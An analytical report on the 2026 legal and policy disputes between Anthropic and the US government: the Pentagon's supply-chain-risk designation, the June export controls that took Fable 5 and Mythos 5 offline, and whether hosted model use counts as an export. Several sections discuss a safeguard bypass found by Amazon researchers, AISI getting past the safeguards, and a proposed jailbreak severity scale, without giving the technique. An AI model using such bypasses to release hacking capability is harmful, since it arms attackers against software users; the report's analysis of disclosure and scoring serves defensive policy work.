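The Pentagon answered that military decisions belong to the elected president and the officials he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operations. This objection reflected a practical worry that a commander would have to call Anthropic in the middle of an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits.

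The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the two limits would have restricted it little in practice, and the argument was mainly about who had the right to set them. That helps explain why neither side would settle for an assurance about the other's intentions.

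Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later.

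### What military contractors had to do

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Hegseth's announcement went further, forbidding any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". A firm that made boots for the army, for example, would have had to stop using Claude for its payroll.

The formal designation of 3 March was narrower. The government said in court that it excluded Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on purchases involving national security systems. A few days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and to write the ban into all current and future contracts with defence companies. Contractors had now received three different versions of the requirements in about a week.

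Trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced "a compliance crisis" because Claude had already helped to produce some of what they sold to the government. Outside defence, one of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic predicted that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. It made this forecast while seeking an injunction, and nobody could test it because Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March.

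### Two designations in two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. The table compares the two designations, using Lin's order and, for the appeals court's ruling, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
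|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence procurement law, 2010 | Supply chain security law, 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct at issue | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Also covers "manipulating" a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court, northern California | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| First decision | Court blocked the designation, 26 March | Court declined to suspend the designation, 8 April |
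| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

The government's account of the danger changed during the California case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it can't access a model once it is on Pentagon systems, the government argued instead that Anthropic might hide a harmful change in a future version. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

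Lin found that many suppliers could slip a hidden change into an update, so the risk was not specific to Anthropic's technology. Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it had publicly questioned and criticised the Pentagon. She ruled that the government had punished the company for protected speech and had not given it the notice and hearing that the Constitution requires. Michael's memo had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, a day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from the company.

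A day later, Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to a military's need for certainty. He accepts that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks a supplier of vital AI creates a real operational risk if it reserves control over lawful uses.

The appeals court's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, reasoned similarly. They accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be "noble" but held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. They noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions for ever. They also held that Hegseth didn't have to examine every contractor's use of Claude before making "a clean break". The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it found that the Pentagon had acted over Anthropic's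 refusal of a contract term, not its views about AI regulation. It treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless, since Anthropic had later made its case to Hegseth and lost.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She was also concerned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

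The two rulings are partly compatible, since the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older, narrower law. They are harder to reconcile on speech, although the courts were reviewing different actions. Lin also reviewed the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, and no risk from Claude in military systems could justify measures that broad. The appeals court reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is easier to defend because a buyer can normally refuse a seller who rejects its terms. But the Pentagon could have bought elsewhere without declaring Anthropic a security risk, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier, so Henderson's objection seems stronger on this point.

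On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. On 20 November, before the court had answered, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was likely to appeal in the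 California case.

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Lawyers at Blank Rome have advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. That may be the cheapest course for a company with both military and civilian work, because it would otherwise have to show which projects had used Claude. But staff on its civilian projects would lose a tool they could still lawfully use.

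### Denying a model to others and using it without limits

Anthropic agreed with the US government that its models should be kept from the country's rivals. When it announced that it was shutting out Chinese-owned firms, at its own expense, it also called for strong export controls. The Pentagon dispute was about the government's own use of Claude, and the Pentagon's measures did not restrict foreign access to it. After the designation, a company in Brazil could use Claude as before, but an American defence contractor could not be sure it was still allowed to.

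A government needs authority over exports or over a company's choice of customers to deny a model to foreigners, but to use the model without limits it needs a contract, or a law that compels the company to supply it. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both compulsion and exclusion at the same meeting, although compulsion implies that the company is essential to national security and exclusion implies that it is a danger. He chose exclusion and gave up a model he had just praised, hoping that other suppliers would accept his terms.

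Other officials still wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On 17 April senior White House officials discussed working with Amodei on it, and news reports around that time said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. Lin took this as evidence that the government did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur. A more charitable reading is that officials distrusted Anthropic's contract terms but still wanted its help in finding software flaws. That position is coherent but hard to reconcile with Michael's finding, seven weeks earlier, that the company was "an unacceptable national security threat".

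## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the White House and Anthropic both described their meetings about Mythos in spring 2026 as productive. But they later disagreed about who should have access. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and that officials approved it. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. According to the *Washington Post*, these included a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications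 firm when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever put on a model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. The US government and Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

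By Thursday, researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding that day to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy did so, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every laboratory's frontier models.

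Herrera and Nolan got this version from two people familiar with Amazon. Politico reported instead that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) left open whether Amazon had run its tests at the government's request. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning to raise the alarm, according to Axios, which did not name the companies.

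The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. Officials told Politico that Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others met that morning and then had trouble reaching Amodei. In three calls, they urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with them on the problem. Amodei asked for more time and information, and argued that a narrow bypass was much less dangerous than one that disabled all the safeguards. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". One official described the export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

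People close to Anthropic deny any begging. They say the government called at about 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down. They also say Anthropic never refused to fix anything. But in both accounts, officials wanted the public model offline that day, and Anthropic kept it running until officials compelled it to act.

### The letter of 12 June

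Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. President Trump had personally authorised the restriction, according to Quartz (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes from the letter, which Bloomberg obtained. Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

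Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, as the Harvard Law Review explains. Such a letter lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company by notifying it, without writing a general rule. Lawyers dispute whether this power covers hosted models. Even if it does, the department would have had to decide each licence application separately, which suits a manufacturer with a few large buyers much better than a service that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

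The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but officials had asked that afternoon for the model to be taken down altogether. No published evidence shows whether they expected a rule about foreigners to lead to a full shutdown.

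According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic too dangerous for the government's own use, and the Commerce Department was now treating its models as too dangerous for foreigners.

### Eighteen days of talks

Talks began the next day. Lutnick and Cairncross represented the government, and co-founder Tom Brown and policy chief Sarah Heck represented Anthropic. By Sunday 14 June, Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington. By 16 June the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Press accounts at the time said officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many outside specialists think no developer can build. On 18 June several members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick asking about his use of export law, and Politico reported that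 a deal was taking shape.

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei stepped back from the negotiations, which reduced friction. Brown met Lutnick in person. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

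Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 was released first despite having fewer safeguards, but the government knew exactly who would be using it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The letter also reserved the strongest hacking model for chosen American organisations, so by this stage the government was treating it as a strategic asset as well as a possible danger to the public.

On 27 June the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable 5's return, although other agencies had already judged it safe, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that a controlled technology ends up with the wrong people. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had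 persuaded officials.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide from 1 July. It restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations, and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other American and foreign partners. A foreign company in Project Glasswing was therefore still waiting for Mythos 5 after the licence requirement had ended.

### How serious the bypass was

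On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the bypass had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It then tested whether weaker models could produce the results in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several of them, including GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

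If Anthropic ran these tests fairly, Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new. The tests are weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker might have achieved by using the bypass on harder targets. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. The public evidence does not settle which is right. In late July, Rasser still considered the technical details unclear, as well as whether any third party had validated them.

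Outside security specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. According to Kahn (2026) in *Fortune*, she agreed that the bypass was easy and might help attackers. But she thought defenders needed the same help more, and that trying to block it would make the model worse for them. About 100 security professionals, including employees of Nvidia, Google and Sophos, signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. They argued that models like Mythos were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories know the work well, but many had also just lost access to a tool they used.

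According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers also tested the original and improved versions of Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, specialists in Lutnick's own department thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted his order. But CAISI's opinion is public only in Anthropic's summary, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5 reported that AISI had got past the safeguards in single exchanges within hours and in longer automated tasks within days.

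One official told Axios that Mythos had set a new bar for hacking ability and that other models did not exceed it. On this view, the danger was what the safeguards were still blocking and might let through next, so it did not matter much that GPT-5.5 could match the examples in Amazon's report. Anthropic was assessing only what the bypass had already produced. A White House official also told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". The government has not published the NSA's assessment.

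Officials also objected to Anthropic's attitude. They had heard Amodei compare the dangers of his technology to a nuclear bomb, and he was now unwilling to take a model down over a known weakness. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said a fix or a pause would have prevented the affair. There is some independent support for distrusting developers on such matters. Gleave, who has tested models for several laboratories, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that these laboratories listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute how severe they are and decide alone when to fix them. This suggests that officials needed a second opinion, which they could have requested from CAISI before the ban, but it doesn't show that Anthropic mishandled Amazon's report.

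### What Anthropic gave in return

To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier with the government's help. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this the safety margin, and Fable 5 launched with a larger one than any earlier model. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this kind of problem. Programmers may now get answers from a weaker model because of a dispute about foreign attackers.

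Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It will give chosen agencies early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and will lend the agencies staff during testing. It will quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show officials its threat reports before publishing them. It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research. It will also work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard.

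Some of this continued nearly two years of joint testing, and Anthropic acknowledges that the commitments mix existing work with new proposals. The government's version is stronger. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He added that the department could restore the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed. The order covered two models, but it led to obligations for models Anthropic had not yet released.

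### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had argued about jailbreak severity without an agreed way to measure it, so Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that it resembles the system security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The early draft that Anthropic published, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), rates jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

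The level depends on four scores. If the first, capability gain, is zero, the assessment stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

Suppose a researcher spends months finding a jailbreak that makes a model reveal one critical flaw in software used by thousands of hospitals. No other tool can find the flaw yet, and the researcher tells only the developer. Two years later, the jailbreak is widely available online, but so are free scanners that detect the flaw.

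| What the score measures | When the researcher reports it | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Highest score, because no other tool finds the flaw | Zero, because free scanners find it |
| Breadth: how many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Zero, because it works on only one flaw | Not needed |
| Ease of weaponisation: how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | High, because the model does most of the work | Not needed |
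| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Zero, because it took months to find and remains secret | Not needed |
| Result | A provisional level, which assessors can raise | CJS-0 |

In the first assessment, the two zeros keep the total low, even though an attack could affect thousands of hospitals. The power to raise the level is meant for such cases, and Anthropic gives the example of a new critical flaw in widely used software. In the second, everyone can now get the jailbreak, but this doesn't change the assessment because nobody gains anything by using it.

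Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's finding would have a capability gain of zero and so score CJS-0. Anthropic's main argument in the dispute was that other models could do the same, and scoring now begins by testing this. This is a sensible first step, because independent testers could check the claim by running the other models. But the baseline rises as public models get better at hacking, so a jailbreak that would have caused widespread alarm in 2025 may score zero even though attackers have become more dangerous.

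Who scores the jailbreaks also matters, because a developer with a popular product has reason to score its own low. Anthropic proposes to use the scores to guide its own response. On 26 June, CNAS proposed four different measures: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it works in long automated tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can obtain it. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before officials decide what to do. That check would have been more useful on 12 June than either side's assurances.

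### Why the government acted

Officials had good reason to be cautious at first. Anthropic had not released the first Mythos to the public because it considered the model too dangerous. Then one of Anthropic's largest investors reported a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, which was available to anyone with an account, and several other companies were worried. It would have been reasonable to ask Anthropic to pause Fable 5 for a few days while specialists checked the finding, even if it later proved minor.

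Caution explains the form of the order less well. A rule based on nationality doesn't stop an American criminal from using the same bypass. The bypass also doesn't explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. According to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, a suspicion that would better explain the order. But this claim comes from one anonymous source familiar with the matter, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it in their talks about the bypass. Officials may simply have chosen export controls because they were the quickest legal tool available.

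Many people suspected retaliation. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and his former "AI czar", had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation, and the Pentagon had tried to drive it out of defence work. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris had made things worse because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute and said the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release as soon as possible.

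His denial alone would prove little, but later events support it. Lutnick and Bessent helped calm the dispute, and Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks. In late June the administration also asked OpenAI, with which it had no comparable feud, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The months of hostility probably made officials less willing to believe Anthropic, which is different from using the bypass as a pretext to punish it.

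Amazon stood to lose money from a ban. According to GeekWire, it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, and it sold access to Claude through its cloud service. Its part also looked suspicious, because Jassy's warning led to the shutdown of another company's best product. However, Jassy had raised concerns about all the leading laboratories' models, and no published evidence shows that he asked for controls on Anthropic's. Less is known about the other five companies, which may have included rivals. Rasser objects to the procedure whatever the companies' motives, because companies can determine public decisions if officials act on their unvalidated private claims.

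The evidence suggests that officials misjudged a real but probably minor problem. Anthropic says weaker models matched everything Amazon had demonstrated, and the government has published nothing to contradict this. Officials had reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but they settled for a better classifier and closer cooperation. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) argues that the ban did little for security because GPT-5.5 remained available, and that it gave OpenAI an advantage while depriving American defenders of a useful tool. He may overstate how close GPT-5.5 was to the model behind Fable 5's safeguards. But his objection holds for the abilities Amazon demonstrated, which anyone could still get from another company throughout the 18-day suspension.

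## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before any court had decided whether it could lawfully impose them. Export law gives the department power over technology that Americans send or disclose to foreigners. A hosted model stays on the provider's computers, and users receive only its answers. If using the model still counts as an export, Commerce can require a licence for every foreign customer of an AI service it considers dangerous. Otherwise, Commerce used a law about transferring technology to regulate a service.

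### Encryption software in the 1990s

The US government had tried to control software before. In the early 1990s it classed encryption software, which scrambles messages to keep them private, as a munition. Anyone who wanted to send a strong version abroad needed permission from the State Department. Weak versions were much easier to export, so Netscape offered Americans a web browser with strong encryption and everyone else one with weaker encryption. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used his institute's spare computers to break a message encrypted with the weaker version in eight days.

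The controls also harmed Americans. Many web servers kept accepting the weak export-grade encryption for years, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make browsers use it, wherever the user lived.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper about an encryption method he had devised, along with its source code, the instructions that programmers write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 and won, first before a trial judge and then, in May 1999, by two votes to one before a federal appeals panel. The majority reasoned that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. They also objected that officials could block publication at their own discretion, with no firm deadline or prompt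 court review.

The appeals court set that ruling aside so that more of its judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules in January 2000. Companies could now export most consumer encryption of any strength after a single technical review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified officials. Bernstein's victory therefore left no binding precedent, but in April 2000 a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

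Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods. The weights of a closed model should be easier to control than encryption was. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, whereas few companies can train a frontier model, and those that keep their weights closed have commercial reasons to guard them. But hosted use raises a problem that Bernstein's case did not, because a user of Fable 5 receives only the model's answers, whereas Bernstein wanted to give people copies of his code.

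### The 2025 rule on model weights

Commerce first put AI models under export control in the last week of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule of 13 January 2025 mainly concerned chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the control list. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would need a licence to send them to any country.

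Most leading developers would not have needed a licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exception that would have let companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries send their weights anywhere except to countries under an arms embargo. An American developer could have copied its weights to a data centre in Brazil without a licence, while a company from Abu Dhabi would have needed one. The Abu Dhabi company might still have needed one if it had trained the model at home, because the rule also applied to weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

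The rule exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models that exceeded the threshold but were weaker than the best open ones. The exemption for closed models was sensible, because a foreigner who could not get one of them could download a better open one.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule. In effect, there was no control on model weights when Anthropic released Fable 5.

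Even if the rule had survived, it would not have applied to a subscriber in France, because the subscriber gets no copy of the weights. So the power Commerce claimed in June 2026 was broader than the one it had given up a year earlier as too burdensome, though Commerce used it on only two models.

### What the law counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is Commerce's main authority over civilian technology that also has military uses. Cremean (2026) defines export controls broadly, as limits on the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. But the regulations Commerce issues under the act mostly govern physical goods, software and technology, and apply to services only in special cases.

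Sending a controlled item out of the country is an export. The law also treats a disclosure inside the country as an export, called a deemed export, if three conditions hold.

1. **The item is technology or source code.** The act defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of some other item. The blueprint for a jet engine is technology in this sense. Object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read, doesn't count here.
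2. **Someone releases it.** A release reveals the technology or source code to another person, for instance when an engineer explains the blueprint or lets a visitor study it. Commerce said in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely being able to get at the technology is not one.
3. **The recipient is a foreign person.** Citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are not foreign persons. An engineer on a work visa is, however long she has lived in California. So is a company incorporated abroad.

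A deemed export needs a licence only if Commerce requires one for that item and the recipient's country. The law treats the release as an export to the country where the recipient most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. A release to an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen is therefore treated as an export to Canada.

The regulations do not apply to published information. Otherwise a lecturer who explained a textbook to a class with foreign students might need a licence.

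The table shows how these rules apply when a developer sends weights to a data centre in Paris, when a user in Paris prompts a model on an American server, and when a French engineer on a work visa prompts such a model from California.

| | Weights sent to Paris | User in Paris | French engineer in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the United States | The weights | The answers | Nothing |
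| What the foreign person receives | A working copy of the model | Text | Text |
| Whether the model has been exported, on the usual reading | Yes | No | No |
| What Commerce would have to show to require a licence | That it controls these weights | That use releases the model, or that the answers are controlled technology | The same as for the user in Paris |

Only the first case is straightforward, and even then an export needs a licence only if Commerce requires one for those weights. The engineer's position would change if she worked for Anthropic and her job gave her access to the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, not ordinary users. Rozenshtein warns that these researchers might include people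 the company needed to fix the problem that worried officials.

### The argument that hosted use exports nothing

Both Commerce letters, of 12 and 26 June, included "deemed exports" in the licence requirement, so Lutnick evidently believed that a foreigner in California could receive an export by using Claude. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, published in the Harvard Law Review that month, gives the main argument against this view. Someone who prompts Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code. If nothing reveals the underlying technology, there is no release, and without a release Commerce has no authority over foreigners inside the country.

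Commerce itself had taken much the same view of other software for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export bureau told companies that remote use of a program in the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Commerce can change its position, but a company that followed the published guidance could not have known that it had done so.

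In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take it as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote use. The bill is only modest evidence of that, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and only one chamber had passed this one.

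Commerce's November rule on rented chips supports the same conclusion, because it restricts sales to foreign data centres and so applies whether or not remote use counts as an export. Even under the bill, Commerce would still have had to show that Fable 5 was an item it already controlled, because the bill covers remote use only of such items.

### The government's best answer

Commerce could argue that access amounts to release because it makes distillation possible. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers such as DeepSeek of using distillation to extract its models' abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that giving a foreigner in the United States the object code of ordinary software is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with great effort.

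The comparison with object code is imperfect, because a distilled model might be more useful than reconstructed code, and because sending object code abroad is an export even though sharing it at home isn't. Still, distillation takes a huge number of requests, so the risk of it would justify limits on bulk use but is a poor reason to cut off someone abroad who wants help with a spreadsheet.

The department has a better argument if it treats the model's answers, rather than the model itself, as the export. Suppose the user in Paris asks how to write a program that breaks into a particular make of router, and the model explains. The answer is information that leaves the United States and reaches a foreign person. Since 2022, US rules have controlled some technology for developing "intrusion software", with exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. A Just Security analysis of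 model outputs says that frontier models can probably generate information controlled under both the civilian rules and the stricter ones for arms. If so, a provider may sometimes export technology without anyone at the company knowing what the model wrote.

This would support requiring a licence for certain answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. Mayer Brown points out that he did not identify any controlled item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. Commerce also doesn't count potential access as a release, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released answers the model hasn't yet written.

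Rozenshtein argues that Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution. Anthropic can't tell in advance which requests will draw out a dangerous answer, so if its filters don't work, the only sure way to keep such answers from foreigners is to keep foreigners off the model. This is the most persuasive defence of the order, but it depends on disputed evidence about how serious the bypass was. The same reasoning would also cover phone calls. An engineer can reveal controlled technology in a call, yet nobody concludes that the phone company needs a licence for each foreign caller. Commerce could answer that a phone company only carries information, while an AI provider's own machine generates it. That difference might justify making the provider responsible for dangerous answers, but it doesn't make harmless answers exports.

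Commerce also had a narrower power that fits hosted services better. Its regulations forbid Americans from knowingly supporting the military-intelligence services of certain countries without a licence, and support can include performing a service. That rule would apply whether or not using Claude is an export. Commerce could have used it to tell Anthropic to keep Chinese military intelligence off its models, but not to block all users in Paris.

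Under the law as it stood in June, using a hosted model was probably not an export of the model, though a few of its answers might have been exports. The commentators differ somewhat in tone. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, before the text of the letter was public. The Harvard Law Review essay, which appeared after the letter was published, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

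### The two powers Lutnick cited

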